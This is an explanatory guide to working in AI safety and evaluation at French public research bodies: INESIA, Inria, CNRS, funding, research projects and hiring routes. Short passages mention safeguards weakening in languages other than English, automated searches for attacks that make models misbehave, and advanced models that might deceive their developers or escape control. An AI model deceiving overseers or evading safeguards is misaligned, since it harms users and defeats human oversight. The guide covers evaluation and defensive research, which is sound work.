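# Working on AI safety and evaluation in French public research institutes

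## The public bodies involved and how INESIA connects them

AI evaluation means measuring what an AI system can do, how reliably it does it, and how it fails or can be misused. In France, public bodies employ many of the people who do this work, along with researchers trying to make AI systems more dependable. Scientists considering a career in these bodies usually look first at Inria, the national research institute for digital science and technology, and CNRS, the national centre for scientific research.

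Since 31 January 2025 France has also had a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA. It is an arrangement under which four existing bodies, including Inria, follow a common strategy. INESIA has no staff of its own, so anyone who wants to work on its projects has to join one of those bodies or a laboratory that collaborates with them.

### Inria, CNRS and the laboratories they share

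Inria specialises in computer science and applied mathematics. Its *Rapport annuel 2024* defines the institute's main mission as contributing to the nation's digital sovereignty through research and innovation, and describes a contract with the State that sets its objectives and resources for 2024 to 2028. Besides academic research, Inria takes on national tasks that a university department would rarely see, such as coordinating the research side of France's AI strategy, a role the State gave it in 2018. CNRS covers every discipline, from particle physics to law, and AI researchers make up a small part of its staff. Both institutes are in the same legal category of public research establishment, and their permanent researchers are civil servants.

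CNRS runs most of its laboratories jointly with universities. In a joint laboratory (*unité mixte de recherche*, or UMR), the partners sign a renewable agreement and agree on a single director. Each partner contributes premises, equipment or money and pays its own staff, so university lecturers, CNRS researchers and engineers from either side work together under different employers.

Inria instead organises its research in project-teams, small groups that each have their own leader and scientific programme. Inria sets them up for a limited period, with evaluations along the way. Most also have outside partners. Ockham, which works on machine-learning methods that need little data and computing power, is typical. Karteek Alahari, one of the two Inria AI managers interviewed in the institute's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), describes it as a team of the Inria centre in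 Lyon shared with the École normale supérieure de Lyon, Claude Bernard University and CNRS. A project-team can also sit inside a joint laboratory, so one person may be employed by CNRS, work under an Inria team leader and have an office in a university building.

Foreign applicants tend to find this confusing. For example, a commission report published by the Élysée, the French presidency, lists Serena Villata as a CNRS research director in AI at the Inria centre of Université Côte d'Azur. The same commission included Juliette Sénéchal, a law professor at the University of Lille who is also deputy to Inria's scientific director. The machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan joined Inria's SIERRA team in Paris through an industrial chair of the Inria Foundation.

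In France, a researcher can work in one institution's team and be employed by another. The employer determines pay, status and promotion, while the team determines the science, the colleagues and most of daily life. A candidate who likes a particular Inria team may be able to join it through a post at CNRS or a university, and should ask the team leader which partners have posts coming up.

### INESIA's four members

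Clara Chappaz, then secretary of state for AI and digital affairs, inaugurated INESIA a few days before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) describes INESIA's mission as bringing together the main national specialists "already in existence". Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, told Inria that the four members had already worked together on evaluation for more than a year, and that Inria's bilateral agreements with the other three went back several years.

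Inria contributes research. It is the only one of the four whose main work is academic science, so it is the obvious choice for someone who wants to publish and choose their own research questions.

LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, contributes testing experience. It measures and certifies many kinds of products, including AI systems. By its own count, LNE has worked in AI metrology for more than fifteen years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of systems for language processing, image processing and robotics (LNE, 2025). Few academic groups have this routine of repeated, comparable tests.

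PEReN, the State's centre of expertise for digital regulation, is based at Bercy, the seat of the economy ministry. It gives technical help to authorities that oversee online platforms. PEReN has worked with Inria since before INESIA was created, through RegalIA, an Inria project that since 2020 has built tools to detect how large platforms' algorithms set prices and rank offers.

ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, contributes knowledge of attacks and defences. For the 2025 summit, ANSSI (2025) presented an analysis of the cyber risks facing AI systems, prepared with partners including LNE and PEReN. According to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026), the agency was receiving so many requests to assess products containing AI that it issued a tender for an outside review of its approach to future evaluations. This suggests that ANSSI has plenty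 of evaluation work, and that its method was not yet settled in August 2026. Candidates would be joining an operational agency rather than a research institute. ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) lists offices at two addresses in Paris, at the Campus Cyber in the La Défense business district, and in Rennes.

CNRS is not a member of INESIA, but its researchers can take part because they share teams with Inria and because, according to Le Voyer, the research programme behind INESIA should involve the whole national scientific community.

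### Who steers INESIA, and who employs its people

SGDSN, the prime minister's secretariat-general for defence and national security, and DGE, the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise, steer INESIA together. At a May 2026 hearing on hybrid warfare, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2026), SGDSN official Yann Briand said its strength was its ability to gather every ministry around a table and make them find a solution. His director, Agnès Romatet-Espagne, called it a "factory of consensus". The hearing was not about AI, but this ability to coordinate explains why the government would put SGDSN in charge of a structure with four members and several ministries behind them.

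The pairing also joins two concerns, national security and industrial policy. ANSSI is particularly close to national security. The State created it in 2009 under SGDSN's authority, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* of a hearing with its director. The steering is more distant for a researcher at Inria. It influences which topics receive priority and money, but the researcher still discusses the next paper with the project-team leader.

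Le Voyer said in the interview with Inria that INESIA has no legal personality and that its launch created no new entity. An organisation needs legal personality to own property, go to court and sign contracts, including employment contracts, so INESIA cannot hire. An engineer who tests models for INESIA is employed by LNE, ANSSI, PEReN, Inria or another partner, and that employer's rules on pay, leave, publication and outside work apply.

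INESIA still appears not to be a separate legal entity in December 2026. Le Voyer's statement from early 2025 remains the clearest one on this, and later events are consistent with it. When funding for a research programme on AI evaluation came in September 2026, Inria launched the programme under its own mandate from the State. On 7 December 2026, Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) reported that INESIA had just issued its first publications, which its members can produce without a separate legal entity. INESIA's status could still change. It is safest for an applicant to check which body a job notice names as the employer, whatever logo appears at the top.

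*Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, by the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, argued for a full French AI authority that would mainly evaluate the performance and risks of the most advanced systems and help companies manage those risks. It called for an evaluation centre in 2024 as a first step, and warned that France was already behind the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore, which had all announced safety institutes in late 2023. INESIA is a lighter structure that meets part of that demand by coordinating existing bodies. This was probably quicker to set up than a new authority, and it left experienced teams where they were. But no single management can open posts, set a salary scale or build a career path for evaluators as a profession. Each member does so for its own purposes.

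### What INESIA is for

The French government's *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025) presents INESIA as a means of creating trust in AI. Le Voyer's account is more concrete and has three parts.

Le Voyer gives the members three tasks. They are to consolidate a research programme on evaluation, led by Inria, and support the regulator in applying the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. They are also to test and compare the performance and reliability of AI systems, building new benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) where none exist, for example in French. LNE also lists three tasks: evaluating the reliability and performance of models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. The two lists overlap heavily, but LNE treats advanced models as a separate category, whereas Le Voyer emphasises breadth.

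Le Voyer considers that breadth the major difference between INESIA and its foreign counterparts. INESIA is France's contribution to the international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that study the risks of advanced AI. LNE counted ten of them in early 2025, including those of the United States, Japan and Kenya. INESIA's remit covers all the systems that the AI Act regulates, generative or not. Le Voyer referred in particular to Articles 8 to 15 of the act, which set requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as robustness, cybersecurity and transparency. The act does not specify how many errors, under what disturbance, make a system insufficiently robust, so INESIA is supposed to supply defensible metrics and test protocols for measuring such requirements.

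INESIA's scope includes extreme risk from the most capable models, but also industrial vision systems, ranking algorithms and much else. This unusually wide remit suits researchers who enjoy measurement problems across many kinds of system, but those interested mainly in extreme risk should expect it to be one subject among many. INESIA's members provide evidence and methods, but INESIA is not the regulator, and others decide on penalties.

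Alahari, Inria's deputy scientific director for AI, argued for coordinating this work on scientific grounds, because research teams around the world study evaluation without any organised effort while new models come out every month. He also described Inria as a neutral actor that can work with everyone concerned. Inria is plausibly neutral commercially, since it does not sell a model of its own. It is less neutral with respect to the State, which funds it, sets its objectives and takes part in steering INESIA.

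### Where the research money comes from

Besides employing researchers, Inria manages national research programmes on the State's behalf, as a "programme agency" for digital science. The agency started work in 2024. Inria's *French Program Agency for Digital Science and Technology* (2025) describes its mission as developing a long-term vision for national programmes and bringing all the interested parties together, with the State, Inria and other players in the field involved in its governance. Executive director Sophie Proust leads the small team that runs it, and Le Voyer is responsible for AI. The agency also helps distribute money to companies by running a call for industrial AI projects for the French government, jointly with Bpifrance, the public investment bank.

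Much of the funding comes from France 2030, a five-year investment plan of 54 billion euros. On 22 September 2026 Inria announced a 13.5 million euro programme under that plan, devoted solely to AI evaluation. *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026), a notice from LaLIST, the documentation service of CNRS, describes the programme's purpose as evaluating the security and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. This appears to be the research programme that Le Voyer promised at INESIA's launch almost twenty months earlier. The notice does not state the period the budget covers, so the annual funding and the number of posts cannot be calculated from it.

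In June 2026, the French government's *France 2030 : lancement d'un programme de recherche pour un numérique écoresponsable* (2026) announced 25 million euros for another Inria programme, on reducing the environmental footprint of digital technology. AI evaluation received a little over half as much. That can support a community of academic teams, but it is hardly enough to pay for the computing power needed for large-scale work on the biggest models.

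PEPR IA, the national AI research programme, is an older and larger source of funding. According to LRI's *PEPR IA*, a notice from a computer science laboratory near Paris, it began with a mission letter of 14 December 2022, in which the government gave CEA, CNRS and Inria two months to design a 73-million-euro programme. Research Professional News' *Government's third major AI announcement in weeks includes funding for fundamental mathematics* calls this an initial budget, to run until the end of 2030. The programme supports projects and chairs in trustworthy AI, frugal AI (systems that need less data, computing and energy) and the mathematical foundations of AI. Safety and evaluation therefore compete with other subjects for a budget more than five times that of the new evaluation programme.

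The three institutions share the management of PEPR IA. CNRS's *National research programme Artificial intelligence (PEPR IA)* names one director from each: Massih-Reza Amini, of the computer science laboratory in Grenoble, for CNRS; François Terrier for CEA; and Alahari for Inria. A team can thus receive PEPR IA money whichever of the three employs its members. The programme supports, among others, Ockham's project on frugal learning, which Inria shares with CNRS and two Lyon institutions. Grants of this kind mostly pay for doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and engineers on fixed-term contracts, while permanent posts depend on each institution's own budget.

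CEA, the atomic and alternative energies commission, is another public employer in this field, more focused on technology and industry than CNRS. Its CEA-List institute has an AI programme led by Cédric Gouy-Pailler, who explained a security incident involving language models to a general audience in CEA's *Les grands modèles de langage sont-ils (aussi) des hackeurs ?* (2026).

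## What safety and evaluation research is done there

French public laboratories do at least five kinds of research on the safety and evaluation of AI. The table lists one starting point for each.

| Kind of work | Team or project | Main employer |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic testing of language models | Flowers, near Bordeaux | Inria |
| Formal guarantees for neural networks | SAIF, Caterina Urban's PEPR IA project | Inria |
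| Audits of platform algorithms | RegalIA, Benoît Rottembourg's project | Inria, working with PEReN |
| Privacy and fairness | PreMeDICaL, Montpellier | Inria, with the medical research institute Inserm |
| AI security | Teddy Furon's research in Rennes | Inria |

CNRS researchers work on most of these subjects too, often through PEPR IA. The programme's first nine projects bring together more than 50 teams, according to LRI, and will hire more than 150 doctoral students over five or six years. Two teams from the same project will jointly supervise more than half of these students, so a newcomer has a second laboratory and often a second employer to consider.

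PEPR IA's founders defined trusted AI as robust, fair, transparent and secure. They chose the nine topics before generative AI was widely used, and only later calls for projects took it into account. A candidate who wants to study language models should therefore check that a "trustworthy AI" project works on them. PEPR IA invited researchers to Rennes in June 2026 for a review of all nine projects, and the list of speakers is a quick way to see who works on what.

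### Automatic testing of language models

The Flowers team studies curiosity, particularly how children and machines learn by setting their own goals. In July 2026 it advertised a doctoral project that would apply this research to finding the abilities and weaknesses of AI models. The advertisement, Inria's *Autotelic Exploration for Automatic Evaluation of Large Generative AI Models* (2026), says that the best models already score close to the maximum on many ordinary benchmarks, and that the questions often appear in models' training data. Flowers therefore wants tests that get harder as models improve and are unlikely to be in their training data.

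The project builds on ACES, a method for writing programming puzzles. Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023), in *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*, developed it mainly at Inria. Each puzzle is a short program that checks a proposed solution. A computer can run the check, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is right. ACES then repeats five steps:

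1. **Keep an archive.** ACES sorts its puzzles by the combination of skills that each one requires, such as recursion or geometry. A list of 20 skills gives about 21,700 possible combinations. The archive started with only 155 puzzles, so more than 99% of the combinations had no example.
2. **Pick a type of puzzle.** ACES chooses a combination at random. Since most combinations are empty, it usually picks one that the archive does not yet cover.
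3. **Generate new puzzles.** ACES finds the three closest combinations that already have puzzles and takes one puzzle from each, favouring hard ones. It shows these to a language model and asks for five new puzzles of the chosen type.
4. **Score them.** Another language model, Llama-3-70B, tries each puzzle 50 times. The difficulty score is 100 × (1 − the share of attempts that succeed), so a puzzle that the model solves five times out of 50 scores 90. ACES throws away any puzzle that the model never solves, because it may be impossible.
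5. **Update the archive.** A language model describes each remaining puzzle and labels the skills it needs. The puzzle then joins the archive, where it can serve as an example in later rounds.

Pourcel and colleagues tested the finished puzzles on 11 language models, some of them specialised in code. On average, the puzzles were three times as hard for these models as those in existing Python benchmarks. The best of the 11 solved 47.3% at the first attempt, whereas GPT-4-turbo had reached 86.6% on HumanEval+, a widely used programming benchmark. Those models are now old, and current ones would probably solve many more of the puzzles. The method will stay useful longer than the scores, because a researcher can replace Llama-3-70B with a stronger model and run the loop again.

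The experiments also showed a weakness in using one model to label another's work. In early trials, the model that wrote the puzzles sometimes produced an easy one but listed rare skills in its description. The labelling model relied on that description, so ACES filed the puzzle under the wrong type and kept reusing it as an example. Pourcel and colleagues reduced the problem by having a model write the description separately, without giving it the skills the puzzle was meant to require.

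The other starting point for the Flowers project, Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), covers almost anything that a language model can do in text, whereas ACES covers only programming. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) developed ACD at the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute in Canada, and describe it in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*. A "scientist" model invents tasks for a "subject" model, which may be a copy of itself. The scientist is given a sample of earlier tasks, proposes a new family of tasks and discards it if it is too similar to what is already in the archive. The subject then tries the tasks several times. Code marks the answers to tasks that have a single correct solution, and a language model judges the rest.

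With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, from logic puzzles to legal interpretation. Each task cost about ten US cents to create. GPT-4o solved a riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row, a weakness a human tester might not have thought to check. About a fifth of the proposals were still new at the end, so the search had not covered all the model's abilities.

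Lu and colleagues also asked people to check the results. These reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic judge's marks agreed with theirs fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. The score falls when the judge marks wrong answers correct or correct answers wrong. The judge marked slightly too many answers correct, and it agreed less with the reviewers on tasks they found very difficult.

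Flowers plans to combine the two methods and extend them. The new system would search for attacks that make a model misbehave, as well as for difficult problems. It would group the weaknesses it finds into categories that people can understand, and write a report on each model. It would also learn from past rounds which types of test are likely to reveal the most, whereas ACES chooses at random.

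Scoring is likely to be the hardest part. ACES can search for very difficult problems because a computer checks every answer. Outside programming, the new system will often need a model as judge, and searching for difficult tests will lead it towards the cases where ACD's judge was least reliable. A good way to check such scores would be useful for evaluation well beyond this project. The team expects the doctoral student to publish at the main AI conferences, release open-source code and work with public agencies on AI safety.

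### Formal guarantees, audits, privacy and security

Researchers in formal verification try to prove that a neural network will not fail on any input in a defined set, whereas testing can only reveal failures. Suppose a sensor reading *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and an artificial neuron calculates 2*x* − 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. Its output must then lie between 0 and 0.2. A verification program passes ranges like this through every layer of the network. If the final range contains only safe outputs, the network is safe for every reading between 0.4 and 0.6.

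The ranges usually become too wide during the calculation, because the program loses information about how the neurons depend on one another. It can then fail to prove something that is true. Much of the research is about keeping the ranges tight without making the calculation too slow. Urban's SAIF project works on formal methods of this kind, and CEA-List develops a verification tool called PyRAT. The approach suits a network that controls a machine, because engineers can state exactly what must never happen. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot, since nobody has an exact definition of a harmful answer. At CNRS in Grenoble, Panayotis Mertikopoulos leads FOUNDRY, a more theoretical PEPR IA project on the robustness and reliability of machine learning.

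RegalIA works on auditing the algorithms of online platforms. Auditors usually cannot inspect the algorithm itself, but they can send it many requests that differ in one respect, such as the customer's location, and compare the prices or rankings that come back. RegalIA's partnership with PEReN puts its researchers in close contact with regulators.

A platform could cheat an audit by recognising the auditor and giving it better answers than it gives ordinary users. In 2025, researchers from Inria, CNRS and the Swiss university EPFL showed that an auditor who checks a platform's answers against a public dataset is easy to fool, because the platform can consult the same data. The auditor needs private knowledge of what the right answers should be. In experiments on two standard datasets, the researchers measured how much unfairness a platform could hide before the auditor noticed. This work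 would suit someone who likes statistics and wants regulators to use the results.

Privacy researchers study what an AI system reveals about the people in its training data. Some organisations train a model together by exchanging updates with their neighbours in a network instead of sharing their data. In 2024 Abdellah El Mrini, Edwige Cyffers and Aurélien Bellet, of the PreMeDICaL team, showed that a participant could still reconstruct others' private data, even without direct contact with them. In June 2025 the French data protection authority, CNIL, announced the PANAME project with ANSSI, PEReN and Inria researchers. The partners are building software to test whether a model leaks personal data. On fairness, Urban and colleagues have used formal verification to check whether a sensitive characteristic, such as a person's sex, can change a neural network's decision.

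AI security includes research on attacks on AI systems, attacks that use them, and ways to trace what they produce. Furon worked with researchers at Meta on a method for invisibly marking AI-generated images. In their 2023 tests, the method identified an image's source more than 90% of the time even after they cropped away nine tenths of the picture, with fewer than one false alarm in a million. Inria's programme agency consulted more than 80 people from the G7 countries in five workshops on agents, which are AI systems that plan and act with some independence. Inria (2026) recommends studying the new threats that arise when agents interact freely with their surroundings, and calls for secure ways to control an agent's identity and access rights.

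ANSSI may appeal more to people who prefer operational questions. It has, for example, issued an opinion on what recent AI-assisted advances in mathematics mean for cryptography. Its staff have to turn new research into advice that government departments and companies can use, often within days.

### International tests and INESIA's first publications

Governments also evaluate AI models together. France takes part in the international network of AI safety institutes, renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members run joint tests to learn about particular models and to find out whether institutes in different countries can measure the same thing in the same way.

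In one exercise in early 2025, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including French, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The safeguards' strength varied by language and type of harm. Human and automatic judges disagreed more in some languages than in others. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may therefore accept it in another language, and an automatic judge may miss the failure. French institutes have a role in testing for this in French.

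A later exercise that year tested agents. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led those on cybersecurity. The participants concentrated on how to run such tests and drew few conclusions about the models. An agent takes many steps and can fail at any of them, so evaluators have to read its actions as well as check the result. These exercises give researchers experience in designing comparable tests, but less freedom than an academic project, because several governments have to agree on the method.

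In France, the closest link between research and routine testing is between Inria and LNE. In May 2024 they signed an agreement to set up a joint AI evaluation programme through a centre that would combine research, experiments and inspection (LNE, 2024). It was also meant to support France's international work and help companies and authorities apply the AI Act.

INESIA issued its first publications on 7 December 2026. In covering them, Boursorama described France as far behind the United States and China in building AI models and hoping for more influence in AI safety. Reading the publications before contacting a team can help candidates learn which subjects the four members have chosen to put forward and, if contributors are listed, who is doing the work.

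### Does INESIA's breadth leave room for severe risks?

Many people use "AI safety" in a narrower sense, to mean preventing catastrophes from the most advanced models. These models might help someone carry out a major cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or they might deceive their developers and escape their control. INESIA has a broad remit, so it has to divide its attention between these dangers and problems like faulty medical software and unfair recruitment tools.

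This breadth makes sense because ordinary AI systems already affect people's jobs, credit and medical care, and the authorities need ways to check them now. LNE and PEReN already have long experience with such systems. Many methods also work for both everyday failures and serious misuse. For example, the loop that Flowers is developing could search for a chatbot's factual errors or for ways to make it help with a cyberattack.

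The argument against it is that severe risks need specialists and sustained attention, and an institute that must help regulators with many products may always have something more urgent to do. The authority that Institut Montaigne proposed would have set different priorities. Other French organisations also work on these risks. In September 2025, the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, a non-profit in Paris, helped launch a call for international "red lines" that AI must never cross.

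Events in 2026 made this concern harder to dismiss. In April the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a government advisory council, examined the reactions to Mythos, an Anthropic model with a strong ability to find and exploit software flaws, and found that they ranged from panic to denial (*IA et cybersécurité*, 2026). In November President Macron invited researchers and business leaders to the Élysée to discuss AI safety (Intelligence Online, *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*, 2026). Severe risks clearly have political attention in France, but they do not always come first. Inria ranked its nine recommendations on agents by urgency, with strategic autonomy first and cybersecurity seventh.

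Supporters of a broad remit can answer that INESIA's tasks already include securing advanced models, and that ANSSI brings expertise in cyberattacks. This argument is convincing for cybersecurity and general evaluation methods, but less so for deception and loss of control, which are not the main subject of any team in the table. Someone who wants to work on those questions could probably do so within a sympathetic team, but should expect to build up the subject there and to look abroad for some of their closest colleagues.

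### Questions to ask a team leader

A conversation with the team leader is the best way to find out how much of this work a team really does. Useful questions include:

- Which AI systems has the team tested in the past year, and did it have access to their inner workings or only to their answers?
- How does the team know that its scores are right, and how often do people check the automatic ones?
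- Which project would pay for this work, when does it end, and does its description mention language models or agents?
- Has anyone in the team contributed to a joint international test or an INESIA publication?
- Who outside the laboratory has used the team's results, and what did they do with them?
- If a test reveals a dangerous weakness, who decides when the researchers can publish it?
- Would the team support a project on deception or loss of control, and who could supervise it?

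## How to get hired, route by route

A team leader can largely choose whom to hire on a fixed-term contract. Permanent research posts usually come through national competitions, in which the team leader can support a candidate but does not decide. The table lists the main routes in rough career order. CRCN (*chargé de recherche de classe normale*) is the entry grade for permanent civil-service researchers.

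| Route | Minimum requirement | Length | Possible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral contract | Master's degree | Three years | Postdoc or engineering post |
| Postdoc | Doctorate | Usually one to two years | Permanent competition |
| Fixed-term research engineer | Usually a master's or engineering degree | Varies by contract | Engineers' competition |
| Inria Starting Faculty Position (ISFP) | Doctorate | Permanent contract | Research director |
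| CRCN | Doctorate or equivalent | Permanent, as a civil servant | Research director |
| Junior professor chair | Doctorate | Three to six years | Research director, after a review |
| PEPR IA chair | Doctorate | Four years | Permanent competition |
| Inria visiting chair | Permanent research post abroad | 6 to 12 months in total, over several years | Longer collaboration |

Foreigners can apply through all of these routes, and there is no general age limit. Researchers from outside the European Union need a residence permit, and the host institution normally supplies the supporting agreement. Many AI teams work in English, but knowing some French helps with administration.

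### Fixed-term posts

A doctoral student usually has an employment contract as well as a university registration. The supervisor normally chooses the candidate, then the employer and the doctoral school approve the choice. Since January 2026, the national minimum salary for a doctoral contract has been 2,300 euros a month before social contributions and income tax. The Flowers project on automatic evaluation is a doctoral opening.

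For postdocs, the team leader again mostly decides whom to hire. Inria's *Post-Doctoral Research Visit F* (2026), an advertisement for a machine-learning post near Paris, offers a contract of 12 to 24 months, starting on 1 November by default. Inria generally prefers people who finished their doctorate recently and in a different laboratory. Its recent offers have paid about 2,800 euros gross a month. For someone with a foreign doctorate, a French postdoc is a good first step towards a permanent post, because colleagues can explain how the juries work and comment on the application.

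Research engineers build the software and test platforms that evaluation depends on. In April 2026, Inria advertised a fixed-term post in Montpellier, *Research Engineer In Biostatistics H/F*. It pays at least 2,692 euros gross a month, depending on degree and experience, with seven weeks of annual leave and ten extra days off. CNRS and Inria recruit permanent engineers through separate competitions. Registration for the CNRS competitions runs from 9 June to 9 July 2026, according to *External competitions for engineers and technicians (M/F)*. The final stage, an interview and sometimes a technical test, takes place between late July and early November. Foreign engineers should check the nationality rules first, as the exemption for researchers may not cover them.

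### Permanent posts at Inria

Inria has two routes to a permanent post for early-career researchers. The ISFP is a permanent contract, while a CRCN recruit becomes a civil servant after a probationary year. Candidates for either post need a doctorate and should agree on a project with the team they want to join.

For CRCN posts, Inria traditionally sets up a jury for each research centre to examine applications and interview a shortlist. A national jury then makes the final decision. The number of posts varies by centre and year, so candidates should ask their chosen centre how many it expects to open and how many people it interviewed last time. In past years Inria has closed applications later in the winter than CNRS, so someone who misses the CNRS deadline may still have time, but should start watching Inria's recruitment page in December.

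CRCN pay follows a national scale. INRAE, the agricultural research institute, puts the 2026 range at 33,096 to 54,126 euros gross a year, including a 4,800-euro bonus. Each step on the scale has an index number, and each index point is worth about 59.07 euros a year. The calculation for the lowest step, index 479, is:

479 × 59.07 + 4,800 ≈ 33,100 euros a year, or about 2,760 a month.

Many recruits start higher because the employer considers earlier research experience. Promotion to the next class raises the ceiling to 68,127 euros. Inria and CNRS use the same index scale, but their bonuses may differ. ISFP pay depends on the contract, so a candidate with both options should ask for a written pay estimate for each.

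### The CRCN competition at CNRS

Anyone with a doctorate or equivalent degree can apply to become a CNRS researcher, whatever their nationality, according to CNRS's *External competitions for researchers (M/F)*. Candidates can apply as many times as they like, and to several competitions in the same year. About a third of the researchers CNRS recruits each year are foreign.

#### Choosing a section

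Discipline sections of CNRS's national committee assess candidates. CNRS's *Renouvellement du mandat des Sections du Comité national de la recherche scientifique* (2024) renumbered the sections for 2025 to 2029, putting computer science in sections 2 and 3, which both include AI. Many guides still place computer science in sections 6 and 7, as CNRS (2024) did. Section 6 now covers atoms, plasmas and lasers, and section 7 the physics of materials.

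At CNRS, section 2 covers machine learning along with program analysis, security and privacy, so it suits research on formal verification or algorithm audits. Section 3 covers language, images, robotics and human-machine interaction, which makes it a good fit for testing language models or autonomous systems. A more mathematical project may fit section 1, which includes statistics and machine learning. CNRS also has an interdisciplinary commission, number 51, for subjects such as AI in biology and health.

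Candidates whose project falls between two sections can apply to both. In 2026, one of the eight people on section 3's main list had also applied to section 2, which did not select them for an interview.

#### Finding host teams and writing the application

Candidates should contact possible host teams several months before the deadline. CNRS's *Critères d'évaluation et recommandations de la Section 02* (2025) strongly recommends naming at least two laboratories, ideally three. *Critères de la Section 3 pour le recrutement* recommends two or three, and treats experience outside the thesis laboratory as evidence that a candidate can fit into a new team. The section selects people for a national post, and CNRS's computer science institute then decides where they will work. Candidates should therefore name only laboratories they would be happy to join.

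Section 2 suggests six or seven pages on past research, including at least one page of context, and about four on the future project. The candidate should also explain how the project would fit into each host team. At least one section member reads each application, but may specialise in another area of computer science. An AI evaluation researcher might therefore start with a simple example of a misleading test score, then explain the method that would correct it.

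The project should include a long-term direction as well as concrete first steps, because CNRS is recruiting for a whole career. Section 2 also counts software, datasets and formal proofs as research results. It considers how original, reproducible and well maintained they are, and who uses them. This helps candidates whose best work is a benchmark or testing tool. Experience of supervising students matters much less at this grade.

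Section 2 accepts up to three letters of support, along with short letters from host teams. None are required, and the jury does not consider them when choosing whom to interview. A strong letter cannot make up for an unclear application. Candidates also do not need a letter from a French department head, according to a hiring committee president writing in the *Zulip Chat Archive* of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

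Foreign candidates should allow time for paperwork. A CNRS researcher's post, *Researcher positions at CNRS in France*, advises them to get a certified French translation of their doctoral certificate. According to C3N's *Section 12*, applications in French and English carry equal weight, but that guide is for another discipline, so computer science candidates should check the current instructions for their own section.

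#### From the shortlist to the final jury

Members of the section form the first jury, sometimes with one or two experts from another section. In 2026 the juries chose their shortlists in February and March and held interviews between March and May. Interviews are short. C3N's *Section 31*, a guide for another discipline, describes a talk where the jury signals the time after nine minutes and then asks questions for 20 minutes. Candidates need to explain their main idea quickly and defend it without slides.

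After the interviews, the jury ranks the candidates it considers suitable. In 2021, CNRS stopped publishing these lists in order of merit. The researchers' union SNCS-FSU promises in *Concours chercheuses et chercheurs CNRS 2026* (2026) to publish the results as they arrive, because CNRS sometimes takes several weeks longer. Candidates waiting for an interview may therefore get news sooner if they also check the union's website.

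A final jury then examines the applications in June or July. For discipline sections, the director of the relevant CNRS institute or a representative chairs the jury, which has ten other members, at least five of them CNRS researchers. The jury does not have to follow the section's ranking. It draws up a main list of successful candidates and usually a reserve list, which CNRS can use if someone declines a post.

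#### The odds in 2026

Section 2's main competition, numbered 02/02, shows how the selection narrows. CNRS's *Concours chercheurs 2026* names 168 people admitted to compete. CNRS kept 28 of them for the next stage, and CNRS declared 14 eligible after the interviews. In the end, CNRS put seven on the main list and five on the reserve list. The main ratios are:

- Reaching the interview stage: 28 ÷ 168 = 16.7%, or one in six.
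- Reaching the main list from that stage: 7 ÷ 28 = 25%, or one in four.
- Reaching the main list overall: 7 ÷ 168 = 4.2%, or one in 24.

| Competition | Admitted to compete | Kept for interview | Eligible | Main list | Overall success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 01/02, mathematics | 398 | 50 | 17 | 9 | 2.3% |
| 02/02, computer science | 168 | 28 | 14 | 7 | 4.2% |
| 03/02, computer science | 161 | 36 | 14 | 8 | 5.0% |

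Most candidates never reach an interview, so making the written application clear to a non-specialist is likely to help more than early interview practice. The percentages apply to each competition separately, so entering two may improve a candidate's chance of getting a post. But the 15 places in the two computer science competitions covered everything from cryptography to robotics, and none were reserved for AI safety, so it makes sense for applicants to have other plans for the year.

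#### Dates for 2027

In the last round, CNRS accepted applications from 13:00 Paris time on 12 December 2025 to 13:00 on 12 January 2026. Section 04 du Comité national's *Informations Concours 2026* (2025) adds that the posts appeared in the *Journal officiel*, the government gazette, only three days before applications opened, so candidates cannot wait for that notice to start writing.

The next round will probably follow a similar calendar. *Competition 2027*, on an unofficial website run by members of Section 08 du Comité national, a physics section, provisionally lists shortlisting for 9 to 12 February and interviews for 1 to 3 March. Computer science candidates should prepare to apply between mid-December 2026 and mid-January 2027 and check the exact dates with CNRS, which does not accept new applications or corrections after the deadline.

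### Junior professor, PEPR IA and visiting chairs

A junior professor chair offers a faster route to a senior permanent post. INRAE's *Tenure-Track Junior Professor Chairs* describes a typical path: the researcher works for three years, passes a tenure review and becomes a research director. At other institutions the fixed-term period can last up to six years. Each chair has an advertised subject, and a selection committee interviews the candidates. The government set minimum pay at a little over 3,400 euros gross a month when it launched the scheme. Applicants may want to ask what the review will measure and what happens if they fail it.

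The PEPR IA chair at Inria suits a postdoc who is ready to lead a team. *AI Research Chair for Emerging Talent (4-year position)* (2026), a notice from the European AI research network ELLIS, lists funding of up to 1 million euros for the project, staff and sharing the results. Candidates need a doctorate in AI, computer science or a related subject, a strong publication record and leadership potential. The deadline was 1 July.

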